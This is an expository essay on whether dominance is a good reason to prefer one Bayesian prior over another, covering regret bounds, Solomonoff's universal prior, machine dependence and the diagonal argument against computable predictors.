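# Is dominance a good reason to choose one prior over another for AI learners?

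## What it means for one prior to dominate another

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, which is a probability distribution over all the data it might see. Bayes' rule fixes how the learner revises its predictions as data arrive, but it does not determine the prior. Statisticians have proposed several principles for choosing one, including symmetry between the possibilities, protection against the worst case and a preference for simple hypotheses. Dominance is another, with roots in information theory and machine learning. One prior dominates another if it gives every possible run of data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. The dominating prior's total prediction loss then exceeds the other's by at most a constant, however long the run of data. Several researchers have taken this guarantee as a reason to prefer the dominating prior, especially the universal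 prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, which dominates every computable prior.

### Priors, mixtures and Bayes' rule

In sequence prediction, a learner sees symbols one at a time and, before each one, gives a probability to every symbol that might come next. The symbols can be coin tosses, letters or daily weather reports. This setting is broad because, as Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, anything a computer can store can be written as a sequence of bits.

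A prior P assigns each finite sequence x a probability P(x) that the data begin with x. The empty sequence has probability 1, and the probabilities of a sequence's one-symbol continuations add up to the probability of the sequence itself. After seeing x, the learner predicts that the next symbol is a with probability P(xa)/P(x). The prior therefore determines the learner's predictions after every possible sequence.

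What a learner can learn depends on its prior. The simplest prior over coin tosses gives each sequence of n tosses the probability 2⁻ⁿ. It predicts heads with probability 1/2 after every history, so a learner that uses it never learns anything. Laplace's rule gives heads the probability (n₁+1)/(n+2) after n tosses of which n₁ were heads, so three heads in a row raise the forecast from 1/2 to 4/5.

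A mixture is a prior built from other distributions. Take a list of hypotheses Q₁, Q₂, and so on, give each a positive weight w(i) so that the weights sum to 1, and set

P(x) = w(1)·Q₁(x) + w(2)·Q₂(x) + …

Dominance is a relation between whole distributions over sequences, though many authors also use "prior" for the weights alone. After the data x, Bayes' rule changes the weight of hypothesis i from w(i) to w(i)·Qᵢ(x)/P(x), and the mixture's next prediction is the average of the hypotheses' predictions under the new weights. The update multiplies each weight by the probability its hypothesis gave the data, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose two weather forecasters start with weight 1/2 each, one gives rain a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3, and it rains. The products are 0.45 and 0.15, so the new weights are 3/4 and 1/4.

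Nothing in this procedure requires the hypotheses to be theories of how the data arise. Zhdanov and Vovk (2009), in *Competing with Gaussian linear experts*, present it as an algorithm for combining the advice of experts, and trace it to work by DeSantis and colleagues from 1988. They call it virtually identical to Bayes' rule, the main difference being that the experts need not follow any fixed strategy. A hypothesis can therefore be a description of the world or simply a forecaster whose record the learner would like to match. (The neural-network architecture called "mixture of experts", in which a router sends each input to a few specialised subnetworks, shares the name but is a way of dividing up computation.)

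### Loss, regret and calibration

Log loss measures how bad a prediction was. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to what happened. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, zero for a probability of 1, and infinite for a probability of 0. The probabilities that the learner gives to the successive outcomes in a sequence x multiply to P(x), and logarithms turn products into sums, so the total log loss on x is exactly −log₂ P(x). This total does not depend on how the learner arrived at its predictions or on the rounds in which the losses occurred.

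Regret is a learner's total loss minus the total loss of a specified competitor on the same data. If the learner's loss over a month is 12 bits and a colleague's forecasts would have had a loss of 9 bits, the learner's regret against the colleague is 3 bits. Regret is negative when the learner has the smaller loss, and it can be small even when both losses are large.

Calibration is a different property from dominance. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. For example, it should rain on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. On a sequence that alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, a forecaster who always says 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated but loses one bit of log loss every round, while someone who spotted the pattern would lose nothing.

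### The regret bound

Prior P dominates prior Q if there is a constant c above 0 such that

P(x) ≥ c·Q(x) for every finite sequence x.

The constant has to work for all sequences at once, whatever their length. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log₂ P(x) ≤ −log₂ Q(x) + log₂(1/c).

The left side is P's total log loss on x, and the first term on the right is Q's. P's regret against Q is therefore at most log₂(1/c) bits, on every sequence and at every step. The derivation doesn't depend on where the data come from, so the bound holds whether they come from Q, from some other random process, or from an opponent who picks each symbol to make P's predictions as bad as possible.

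Under log loss, a constant bound on regret also implies dominance, so the two conditions are equivalent. If P's regret against Q never exceeds k bits on any sequence, then P(x) ≥ 2⁻ᵏ·Q(x) for every sequence x, so P dominates Q.

No prior can dominate a different prior with c = 1. The probabilities that a prior gives to all sequences of a given length sum to 1, so if P gives one sequence more probability than Q does, it must give another sequence of that length less. A dominating prior therefore always does worse than its competitor on some data. This kind of dominance differs from accuracy dominance in epistemology, where one set of beliefs scores better than another in every possible world.

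Mixtures are the standard example. A mixture P(x) = Σᵢ w(i)·Qᵢ(x) has no negative terms, so P(x) ≥ w(i)·Qᵢ(x), and the mixture dominates each of its hypotheses with c = w(i). Its regret against hypothesis i is at most log₂(1/w(i)) bits. With N equally weighted hypotheses, this bound is log₂ N, so a mixture of a thousand has regret of at most 10 bits against any of them.

For example, suppose one expert, "even", always gives the symbol 1 a probability of 1/2, and another, "tilted", always gives it 3/4. The two experts start with equal weights, and the data are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1.

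| Round | Symbol | Mixture's forecast for 1 | Weight of "tilted" afterwards | Mixture's total loss (bits) | Total loss of "tilted" (bits) | Regret (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.650 | 0.69 | 1.30 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.673 | 0.53 | 2.91 | 2.83 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.632 | 0.63 | 3.57 | 3.25 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.657 | 0.72 | 4.18 | 3.66 | 0.52 |
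| 6 | 1 | 0.679 | 0.79 | 4.74 | 4.08 | 0.66 |

"Tilted" has the lower loss of the two experts after every round, and the mixture's regret against it stays under log₂ 2 = 1 bit. By Bayes' rule, the regret against an expert equals the logarithm of the factor by which that expert's weight has grown. The column of weights shows "tilted" going from 0.5 to 0.79 after six rounds, so the regret is log₂(0.79/0.5) = 0.66 bits. The regret can't exceed 1 bit because a weight that starts at 0.5 can at most double before it reaches 1. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give the same intuition in *Embedded World-Models*. They note that before the learner's loss relative to an expert could exceed the bound, the learner would have put all its weight on that expert and would be copying it exactly.

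Different data can change which prior loses fewer bits, but they don't change the bound. If the sequence had been ten 0s in a row, "even" would have lost 10 bits and the mixture 10.999.

### Learning the truth, or keeping up with competitors

The bound can be understood in two ways. In the first, Q is the process that generates the data. Statisticians call a mixture realizable, or well specified, when that process is among its hypotheses, and misspecified when it is not. In the realizable case, the bound implies that P learns to predict as Q does. P's regret, averaged over the data Q would produce, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and it is at most log₂(1/c) for data of any length. This average is a sum of one term per round, and each term measures how far P's prediction is from Q's and is never negative. Since the sum stays below the same limit however many rounds there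 are, the terms must shrink towards zero, so P's predictions approach the true probabilities.

*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) shows that if the true process has weight w in the mixture, the expected sum over all time of the squared distances between predicted and true probabilities is at most ln(1/w). For a weight of one in a thousand, this bound is 6.9, so the squared distance is expected to exceed 0.01 in at most about 690 rounds. If the true process is deterministic and the learner always guesses the symbol it finds most probable, each wrong guess means that it gave the right symbol a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to its log loss. Leike uses this to show that the learner makes at most log₂(1/w) wrong guesses in all, which is nine for the same weight.

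On the other understanding, Q is only a competitor, and the bound guarantees that the learner will do nearly as well as Q on any data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls the two aims reliability and optimality. A reliable predictor converges to the truth across some class of possible truths, while an optimal one succeeds whenever any predictor in some pool does. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, treat the two as ends of a single scale. At one end the data come from one of the learner's hypotheses, at the other the data are an arbitrary sequence, and in between they come from some process in a class wider than the hypotheses. Vituri and Feder find that, under certain regularity conditions, the smallest worst-case regret a learner can secure in the intermediate setting is about what it would be if the data did come from one of the hypotheses, so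 the unavoidable regret depends far more on the range of hypotheses than on the range of possible truths.

That result concerns regret, though, which measures the learner's loss relative to the best hypothesis, so it guarantees good predictions only if the best hypothesis predicts well. On the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on, "even" loses 1 bit a round forever. The mixture of "even" and "tilted" loses at most 1 bit more than that in total, but neither "even" nor the mixture picks up the obvious pattern. The guarantee also covers only predictive loss. If the data come from one of the hypotheses, the learner's probabilities converge to the true ones and so become calibrated in the long run. Without that assumption, Demski and Garrabrant warn that the learner's probabilities may not be calibrated, its weights can oscillate forever, and its estimates of quantities such as a mean can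 be arbitrarily bad.

The competitive understanding also has a condition, because regret compares two predictors on the same data. *Competitive on-line learning with a convex loss function* states an assumption that this field usually leaves unstated, that the decision maker is "small" and its decisions do not change what it later observes. The mathematics holds without this assumption, but the interpretation becomes doubtful, because if the learner's choices affect the data, a competitor making different choices would have seen different data.

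### Weaker relations between priors

Dominance is a strong condition, and a learner can still learn a lot without it. Leike's thesis ranks several weaker relations. In each, P is the learner's prior and Q is the process that generates the data.

| Relation | Condition | What it still guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | P(x) ≥ c·Q(x) for every x, with one constant c | Regret of at most log₂(1/c) bits on every sequence; P's beliefs converge to Q's on all questions, including those about the infinite future |
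| Absolute continuity | Any event to which P gives probability 0 also has probability 0 under Q | The same convergence of beliefs; regret stays finite on almost every sequence, but with no common limit |
| Weak dominance | P's regret divided by the number of rounds tends to 0, with Q-probability 1 | Average regret vanishes; P's predictions are far off in a vanishing share of rounds |
| Local absolute continuity | Any finite sequence to which P gives probability 0 also has probability 0 under Q | P's predictions remain defined; regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds |

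Each relation implies all those beneath it. An example from Leike shows that absolute continuity does not imply dominance. Let P be a fair coin throughout, and let Q give 1 a probability of 2/3 until the first 0 appears and then behave like a fair coin. On an unbroken run of 1s, P's regret grows by 0.415 bits a round without limit, so P does not dominate Q. But under Q, a 0 eventually appears with probability 1, and from then on P and Q make identical predictions. The learner therefore loses the guarantee only for sequences that the true process would almost never produce. That hardly matters to someone who believes that Q generates the data, but it matters to someone who treats Q as a competitor and makes no assumption about the data.

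Replacing dominance with absolute continuity also loosens the bound on wrong guesses only slightly. Under dominance, the expected number of extra mistakes, compared with a predictor that uses Q itself, grows at most like the square root of that predictor's own mistakes. Leike shows that under absolute continuity the bound worsens only by terms in the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

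Weak dominance guarantees less. Suppose the data are all 1s, and P predicts 1 with certainty except in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where it gives 1 a probability of 1/2. After a thousand rounds its regret is only 10 bits, and its average regret per round tends to zero. But the lapses never end, and the forecast at each one is as bad as it was in the first round. Local absolute continuity guarantees almost nothing. For example, a coin that lands heads with probability 1/3 satisfies it with respect to a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3, yet a learner that uses the first coin's probabilities to predict the second loses an extra third of a bit per toss, on average, forever.

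A further relation lets the constant depend on length. P dominates Q with coefficients f if P(x) ≥ Q(x)/f(n) for every x of length n. This covers the many practical cases in which the hypotheses form a continuum and no single hypothesis has positive weight. For example, Laplace's rule is a mixture of all possible coin biases. It gives a sequence with n₁ heads and n₀ tails the probability n₁!·n₀!/(n+1)!, which is at least 1/(n+1) times the sequence's probability under any single bias. Its regret is therefore at most log₂(n+1) bits, or just under 10 bits after a thousand tosses. If f grows more slowly than any exponential, P also weakly dominates Q.

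### The argument from dominance

The case for choosing a prior by dominance has four steps:

1. P dominates Q.
2. So P's regret against Q is at most a constant, on every sequence.
3. A constant is a small price to pay over a long run of data.
4. So choose P rather than Q.

Dominance is best known as an argument for Solomonoff's universal prior. Hutter calls dominance the mixture's most important property, and presents the universal prior as dominant and "superior to all other priors". Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, say the universal prior's essential property is that it dominates all other such priors. According to Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, any other reasonable choice of weights gives about the same bounds or weaker ones. Sterkenburg doubts much of what others claim for Solomonoff's theory,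 but agrees that dominance is the property that provably makes the prior reliable, and sees no clear role left for the prior's preference for simplicity.

Bounded regret follows from dominance by simple arithmetic. Any constant bound makes the average regret per round vanish in the limit, but for a learner with limited data, the size of the constant matters. Hutter considers an unspecified constant of 100 reasonable, and perhaps even one of 2³⁰, but not one of 2⁵⁰⁰. On binary data, a learner that always assigns probability 1/2 to each outcome loses one bit per round, so after n rounds its regret against any competitor is at most n bits. A guarantee of 100 bits is therefore no better than this for the first 100 rounds, and a guarantee of 2³⁰ bits is no better for the first billion. Over a trillion rounds, either bound would be negligible on average.

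The bound shows only that P is never much worse than Q, which is not enough reason to choose P, since Q has no regret against itself. The argument is stronger when P strictly dominates Q, meaning that P dominates Q but Q does not dominate P. In that case, for any number of bits, there is some sequence on which Q's regret against P exceeds that number. For example, the mixture of "even" and "tilted" strictly dominates "even" alone. Choosing the mixture risks 1 bit, while choosing "even" risks an average of about 189 bits per thousand rounds if the data come from a source that produces 1s three-quarters of the time. This is a good argument for the mixture when the possible loss from choosing it is small and there is a real danger that the data come from a source that "even" predicts badly.

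When two priors dominate each other, dominance gives no reason to choose between them. If the starting weights of "even" and "tilted" are changed from one half each to 0.99 and 0.01, the original and new mixtures dominate each other. The equal mixture has a regret of at most 0.99 bits, and the lopsided one has a regret of at most 5.64. Applying the four steps in each direction leads the learner to choose each mixture over the other. The learner could compare the sizes of the bounds instead, but a better bound need not mean better predictions. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, a forum essay, compares two ways of weighting the same hypotheses. One has the best provable bound, up to a constant, among all weights that a program can approximate from below, yet the two resulting mixtures give every sequence the same probability up to a constant factor.

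A prior can also support good choices without dominance. In another of Leike's examples, a coin lands heads with probability 1/3, but the learner is certain that the probability is 1/4. Its log-loss regret against the true probabilities grows without limit, by about 25 bits per thousand tosses on average. But if it only has to predict heads or tails, it predicts tails every time, as would someone who knew the true probability, so it makes no extra mistakes.

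## Solomonoff's universal prior

A learner that mixes two forecasters won't fall far behind either of them. Solomonoff's prior gives the same guarantee for every forecaster that a computer program can implement. It dominates every computable prior, and no computable prior dominates it, which makes it the strongest case for the argument from dominance.

### Feeding random bits to a computer

The construction starts with a monotone Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads input bits one at a time, writes output bits one at a time, and never erases its output. If the input bits come from tossing a fair coin, any particular string of k bits has probability 2⁻ᵏ. The probability that the output begins with a sequence x is the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over all the inputs that make the machine print x, where each input is counted only up to the bit at which x is complete.

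For example, take a machine that starts by reading one bit. If the bit is 1, it prints 1s forever. If the bit is 0, it copies the rest of its input to its output. A run of n 1s has probability 1/2 + 2⁻ⁿ/2, and every other sequence of n bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ/2. After three 1s, the probability of a fourth is 17/18. This distribution is a mixture with weight 1/2 on "all 1s" and weight 1/2 on a fair coin, and the weights come from the random choice of the first bit.

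Some machines sometimes print 011 and then run forever without printing anything else. For such a machine, the probability of 011 is greater than the probabilities of 0110 and 0111 combined, so the probabilities form a semimeasure rather than a probability distribution. A semimeasure can still be used for forecasting, but the probabilities it gives to 0 and 1 as the next bit can add up to less than 1.

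A program can approximate these probabilities from below. It runs all possible inputs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adds 2⁻ᵏ to its estimate whenever it finds another k-bit input that prints x. The estimate rises towards the true value, but the program can't bound the remaining error, because an input that has printed nothing so far might still print x later. A function that a program can approximate this way is called lower semicomputable. Every monotone machine defines a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and Wood and colleagues note that the converse also holds, apart from a technicality about the empty sequence.

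The construction needs semimeasures because no program can list all the computable probability distributions and nothing else. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, explains that Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's idea rigorous, therefore enlarged the class slightly, to the lower semicomputable semimeasures. A program can list all of these, and they include every computable distribution.

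### The dominance theorem

A universal machine can imitate every monotone machine. Its input begins with a code for machine number i, written so that the universal machine can tell where the code ends, and continues with the input for machine i. If the code has k(i) bits, random tosses spell it out with probability 2^(−k(i)), and from then on the universal machine behaves like machine i on random input. Its output probabilities are therefore a mixture:

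M(x) = 2^(−k(1))·M₁(x) + 2^(−k(2))·M₂(x) + …

Every lower semicomputable semimeasure appears somewhere in this sum. Like any mixture, M dominates each of its hypotheses, here with the constant 2^(−k(i)).

A second construction writes down the mixture directly. The definition in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) numbers the lower semicomputable semimeasures and gives number i the weight 2^(−K(i)), where K(i), the Kolmogorov complexity of i, is the length of the shortest program that prints i. These programs are also self-delimiting, so none of them is the beginning of another, and this keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1. A hypothesis with a 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Writing K(ν) for the complexity of a semimeasure ν, the dominance theorem for this mixture is

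ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν))·ν(x) for every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν and every finite sequence x.

Researchers had long known that the two constructions agree up to a constant factor. Wood and colleagues proved that they define exactly the same set of priors, again leaving aside the empty sequence. Any prior built from a universal machine can also be built from some choice of lower semicomputable weights, and vice versa.

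### What the theorem guarantees

If a computable process μ generates the data, the theorem implies that the universal prior's regret against μ is at most K(μ) bits on every sequence (plus a constant for the prior that comes from random input). If μ has a 100-bit program, a learner who uses the universal prior without knowing μ loses at most 100 bits more than one who knew μ from the start.

A bound on prediction errors follows, because the average regret is a sum of one Kullback–Leibler divergence per round. Let p be the true probability that the next bit is 1, and q the learner's forecast. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that 2(p − q)² is no larger than that round's divergence, measured with natural logarithms. To convert the bound of K(μ) bits to natural logarithms, multiply it by ln 2. The expected sum of 2(p − q)² is then at most K(μ)·ln 2, and so

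expected sum of (p − q)² over all rounds ≤ (ln 2 / 2)·K(μ) ≈ 0.35·K(μ).

For a source with a 100-bit program, the limit is about 35. On average, the learner's forecast will be off by more than 0.1 in at most about 3,500 rounds, even if the data never end.

Hutter states the bound for a different measure of distance between forecasts and extends it to decisions. Suppose each decision carries a loss between 0 and 1, and the decisions do not affect the data. The square root of the learner's expected total loss is then at most √(2·K(μ)·ln 2) greater than the square root of the expected total loss of someone who knows μ. This difference is about 11.8 when K(μ) is 100 bits. If someone who knows μ expects to lose 10,000 in total, the learner expects to lose at most about 12,500. If someone who knows μ expects to lose a million, the learner expects to lose at most about 1,024,000, which is 2.4 per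 cent more.

Comparing the universal prior with Laplace's rule illustrates the benefit of strict dominance. Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise, assuming that the sun had risen on each of 1,826,213 days since the creation. Over that many days the rule loses 20.8 bits, and its loss keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of days. The universal prior's loss on an unbroken run of sunrises never exceeds a fixed limit, the complexity of that run. Hutter also notes that Laplace's rule gives probability 0 to all future ravens being black, however many black ravens a learner has seen, whereas under the universal prior this probability approaches 1 as the learner sees more black ravens.

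The universal prior can never predict much worse than Laplace's rule, because Laplace's rule has a short program. Hutter observes that this guarantee helps even when no program can calculate the true source. If a coin's bias is an uncomputable number, for example, Laplace's rule still predicts the coin well, and so does the universal prior, with an extra loss of at most the complexity of Laplace's rule.

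These guarantees limit the total error but not when errors occur. Hutter proves that after n 1s in a row, the universal prior assigns probability 2^(−K(n)) to a 0, up to a constant factor. Since K(n) is small when n has a short description, the learner assigns a higher probability to a 0 at round 2²⁰ than at a typical round near a million. These probabilities have a finite sum, so they cannot often be large.

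### Whether the weights are optimal

Any positive, lower semicomputable weights over the same list would also produce a dominating mixture. Hutter's case for 2^(−K) is that no reasonable alternative gives a much better bound. Let w be another set of weights, and let K(w) be the length of the shortest program that approximates them from below. The weights w provide a way to describe any hypothesis ν: give the program for w, followed by about log₂(1/w(ν)) further bits that pick out ν. This description cannot be shorter than the shortest one, so, up to a constant,

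K(ν) ≤ log₂(1/w(ν)) + K(w).

The alternative weights give a regret bound of log₂(1/w(ν)). For any ν, this bound can therefore be lower than K(ν) by at most K(w) bits plus a constant. Weights with a 200-bit program can improve the bound for some favoured sources by at most about 200 bits. Hutter adds that for most sources, a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable.

*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* presents the same result as a dominance relation between weights. The function 2^(−K(i)) is lower semicomputable, and for every lower semicomputable w there is a constant c above 0 such that 2^(−K(i)) ≥ c·w(i) for every i. The bound from w can therefore be better by at most log₂(1/c) bits. This theorem covers only lower semicomputable weights. The essay also considers weighting each hypothesis by the probability that random bits spell out a code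 for it. These weights are probably not lower semicomputable, so the theorem does not rule out that they sometimes give better bounds.

A regret bound also depends on how one writes the mixture. A comment under the essay gives an example in which ν is the equal average of two other hypotheses, ν₀ and ν₁. Giving all three a weight of 1/3 produces the same mixture, and so the same predictions, as giving ν₀ and ν₁ a weight of 1/2 each. But the regret bound against ν₀ is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits with the first set of weights and 1 bit with the second.

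According to the essay, the weights 2^(−K) are "ultimately arbitrary". Any two lower semicomputable mixtures of all the lower semicomputable semimeasures dominate each other, because each mixture is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure and is therefore one of the hypotheses in the other.

### A change of machine

The same reasoning applies to universal machines. If A and B are universal, there are constants c and C above 0 such that

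c·M_A(x) ≤ M_B(x) ≤ C·M_A(x) for every x.

There are infinitely many universal machines, and dominance therefore ranks none of their priors above another.

How much the choice of universal machine matters depends on what is held fixed. Sterkenburg points out that if the two machines are fixed and the data grow, the difference in loss per symbol tends to zero. If the data are fixed and the machines can vary, the ratio between the two probabilities can be anything.

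To illustrate the difference, suppose A is a universal machine with a 20-bit program that prints 1s forever, and A's prior loses 20 bits in total on a long run of 1s, all within the first hundred rounds. We can build two more machines from A.

- Machine B starts by reading up to a thousand input bits. If they are all 0, it passes the rest of the input to A. If it meets a 1, it stops checking and copies the rest of the input to its output.
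- Machine C prints a thousand 1s followed by 0s forever if its first input bit is 1. If its first thousand input bits are all 0, it passes the rest to A. On any other input it prints nothing.

B and C are universal because each can simulate A, which can imitate every machine. Their priors each give every sequence at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the probability that A's prior gives it. For a source that A can describe in K(μ) bits, the upper bound on regret therefore rises from K(μ) to K(μ) + 1,000 bits. If the data are all 1s, the three priors behave as follows.

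| 1s seen so far | Total loss of A (bits) | Total loss of B (bits) | Total loss of C (bits) | A's forecast for another 1 | B's forecast | C's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 100 | 1 | almost 1 | 0.50 | almost 1 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 1 | almost 1 | 0.50 | 2⁻¹⁰¹⁹ |
| 1,001 | 20 | 1,001 | 1,020 | almost 1 | 0.50 | almost 1 |
| 1,020 | 20 | 1,019 | 1,020 | almost 1 | 0.75 | almost 1 |
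| 10,000 | 20 | 1,020 | 1,020 | almost 1 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

After a thousand 1s, A's prior gives another 1 a probability near one, B's gives it one half, and C's gives it a probability near zero. B's extra loss builds up at one bit a round, while C's prior loses 1,019 bits in a single round. The same constant bounds the total extra loss in both cases. Averaged over a million rounds, that loss is a negligible thousandth of a bit per round, but the low average would not help a learner that had to act on the thousand-and-first forecast.

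A learner could try to break the tie by comparing constants. On an ordinary machine A, a short code can imitate B or C, because "a thousand 0s" is easy to describe, so A's regret against either of them is likely to be far below 1,000 bits. This is a sensible reason to prefer A, but it depends on the size of the constants, and nobody has turned such comparisons into a general rule for selecting one machine. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) describes Markus Müller's attempt to define a version of the prior that does not depend on a machine. Müller concluded that there is "no way to get completely rid of machine-dependence". Solomonoff long considered this dependence a serious flaw but later accepted the choice of machine as a subjective element that carries prior information.

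Changing the machine only adds to the bound under log loss, but it can multiply the bounds in other guarantees. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines predictors that approximate the universal mixture well on average over the possible sources. If complexities on two machines differ by up to c bits, the sources' weights can differ by a factor of up to 4ᶜ, which is about a million when c is ten. The constants in the average-case guarantee grow exponentially with c.

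### Replies to machine dependence

One reply is to count as predictions only the claims that hold for every choice of universal machine. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, discuss a theory that does this, in which the universal prior governs what an observer experiences next. They contrast a pair of universal priors with a pair of coins, one fair and one very slightly biased. The ratio between the two coins' probabilities for a run of 1s grows exponentially with the run's length, whereas the ratio between two universal priors always stays within fixed limits. The machine must stay the same as the data grow, and the theory's claims mainly concern long sequences.

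This is a reasonable standard for a mathematical theory, and the theory still yields substantive results. After a long enough run of 1s, for instance, every universal prior assigns a high probability to another 1. If a computable source generates the data, every universal prior's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, and so to each other's. (Sterkenburg's chapter adds that for any two of these priors, there are individual sequences on which their forecasts never come to agree.) But a learner has to make a forecast now, using one particular prior. In the example, the three machines do not all give the same forecast for round 1,001, and no fixed number of observations is enough for every machine, because the example could have used a billion bits instead of a thousand.

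Hutter accepts that predictions for short sequences can be arbitrary and proposes that the learner put all its scientific knowledge in front of the data. The whole sequence is then long, and its continuation should depend less on the choice among reasonable machines. In the example, a large body of compressible knowledge would overcome B's thousand-bit handicap before the new data began, and the hypothesis C weights most heavily would fail as soon as the knowledge differed from a run of 1s. The proposal would not help with a machine that had a one-bit program for outputting the same knowledge, then a thousand 1s, then 0s. To exclude that machine, the learner needs a standard for which machines are reasonable.

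*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that people agree on one reference machine as a Schelling point, an option that everyone chooses because they expect others to choose it too. They would run programs in their preferred languages through interpreters. If they picked a machine on which the constants were small, the exact choice would matter little. This convention could work well in practice, but the reasons for adopting it would be convenience and simplicity rather than dominance, since C's prior is as dominant as the agreed one.

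Another idea is to average over all universal machines instead of choosing one. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) does this to model learning from a dataset of separate sequences. It gives each machine a hyperprior weight and mixes the machines' priors using these weights. As the learner sees more sequences, machines that predicted the earlier ones well gain weight. The total regret on the dataset, relative to the machine that generated it, is at most the logarithm of one over that machine's hyperprior weight, so the average regret per sequence tends to zero as the dataset grows.

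Young also proves that the set of these mixtures is the same as the set of universal priors. A mixture of mixtures is a mixture, with the weights multiplied together, so each hyperprior gives a prior that a single universal machine already produces. Conversely, every universal prior can be written as an average over universal machines. Young therefore says that the method depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff's depends on the machine.

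The example shows how much the hyperprior matters. If A, B and C start with a weight of one third each and the data are a thousand 1s, C's prior has lost 1 bit and A's has lost 20. C then has nearly all the weight, and the average gives another 1 a probability of about one in 500,000. If C instead starts with a weight of one in a trillion, and A and B share the rest equally, the probability of another 1 is above 99.999 per cent. The second hyperprior seems much more sensible, but both produce universal priors that dominate each other.

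### Dominance and Occam's razor

Many writers have taken Solomonoff's theory to justify Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. They argue that the universal prior favours sequences with short programs and that its predictions provably converge to the truth, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. In the 2016 paper, Sterkenburg traces this argument to the field's standard textbook, by Li and Vitányi, and rejects it.

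The rejection relies on a proof by Wood and colleagues that Solomonoff's priors are exactly the mixtures of lower semicomputable semimeasures with lower semicomputable weights. We can therefore describe the same predictors without mentioning program length, as Bayesian learners that assume an effective source, meaning one whose probabilities a program can at least approximate from below. The convergence theorem is then an instance of the general result that a mixture learns to predict as the true source does if that source is among its hypotheses. It shows that learners who assume an effective source predict reliably when the source is effective, so the conclusion repeats the assumption.

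We can rearrange the weights of the first million hypotheses on the list so that those with the longest programs get the largest weights. The weights are still positive and have the same sum, so the new mixture still dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure. The proof of convergence still works, with different constants. The learner could not favour complexity across the whole list, because infinitely many weights with a finite sum must eventually become small. But this limit applies to any mixture of infinitely many hypotheses, whatever the reason for choosing its weights.

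In the 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg adds that even the link between probability and program length is optional. Feeding a universal machine tosses of a biased coin gives the same set of priors as using a fair one, provided that the machine's codes suit the coin. If the coin lands on 1 two-thirds of the time, a 10-bit program of all 1s has a probability of about 1.7 per cent, while an equally long program of all 0s has about a thousandth of that. Since the resulting prior is dominant whichever coin is used to describe it, Sterkenburg attributes its reliability to its dominance.

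A prior can be dominant without coming from Solomonoff's construction. Wood and colleagues describe a prior that gives the first bit a probability of exactly 1/2 of being 0 or 1, then treats the remaining bits as a universal prior would. It is lower semicomputable and dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, but no universal machine produces it. A universal machine's prior always gives some probability to the output stopping at any given point, and this prior gives none to the output stopping before the first bit. Wood and colleagues leave open whether the extra properties of Solomonoff's priors improve prediction.

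A defender of Occam's razor can answer that simplicity affects how quickly the learner succeeds. The bound K(μ) is lower for sources with short programs, so if the world's regularities are simple, a learner whose prior favours simplicity will find them sooner. That is a good reason for such a prior, but it assumes that the world's regularities are simple, and which regularities count as simple depends on the machine. In the example, the shortest program for printing 1s forever is 20 bits long on machine A and 1,020 bits long on machine C. On machine C, a one-bit program prints a thousand 1s followed by endless 0s.

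## Priors that strictly dominate the universal prior

If strict dominance is a reason to prefer the universal prior to every computable prior, it is an equally good reason to replace the universal prior with any prior that strictly dominates it. For every prior, computable or not, there is another that strictly dominates it, so this series of replacements has no end.

### A sequence that defeats any computable predictor

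The proof goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who in 1963 criticised Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. Putnam held that a universal method should eventually pick up every computable pattern and that a computer should be able to carry it out, but no method meets both conditions.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence one bit at a time by always choosing the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. Each bit then had a forecast probability of at most 1/2, so the predictor incurs at least one bit of log loss in every round. But the sequence is computable because the predictor is, so a forecaster who runs the program that prints it incurs no loss.

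Against Laplace's rule, for example, the first forecast gives 0 and 1 equal probability, so the sequence starts with 0. The rule then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so 1 comes next and the probabilities are equal again. The sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. After ten bits Laplace's rule has lost 11.4 bits, and a forecaster who expected the alternation has lost none.

A program can compute some probabilities only to a chosen precision, so it may be unable to tell which of two nearly equal forecasts is lower. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, therefore uses estimates. If the estimates are within 0.01 of the true values, the bit with the lower estimate has a true probability of at most 0.51, and the predictor still loses at least 0.97 bits a round.

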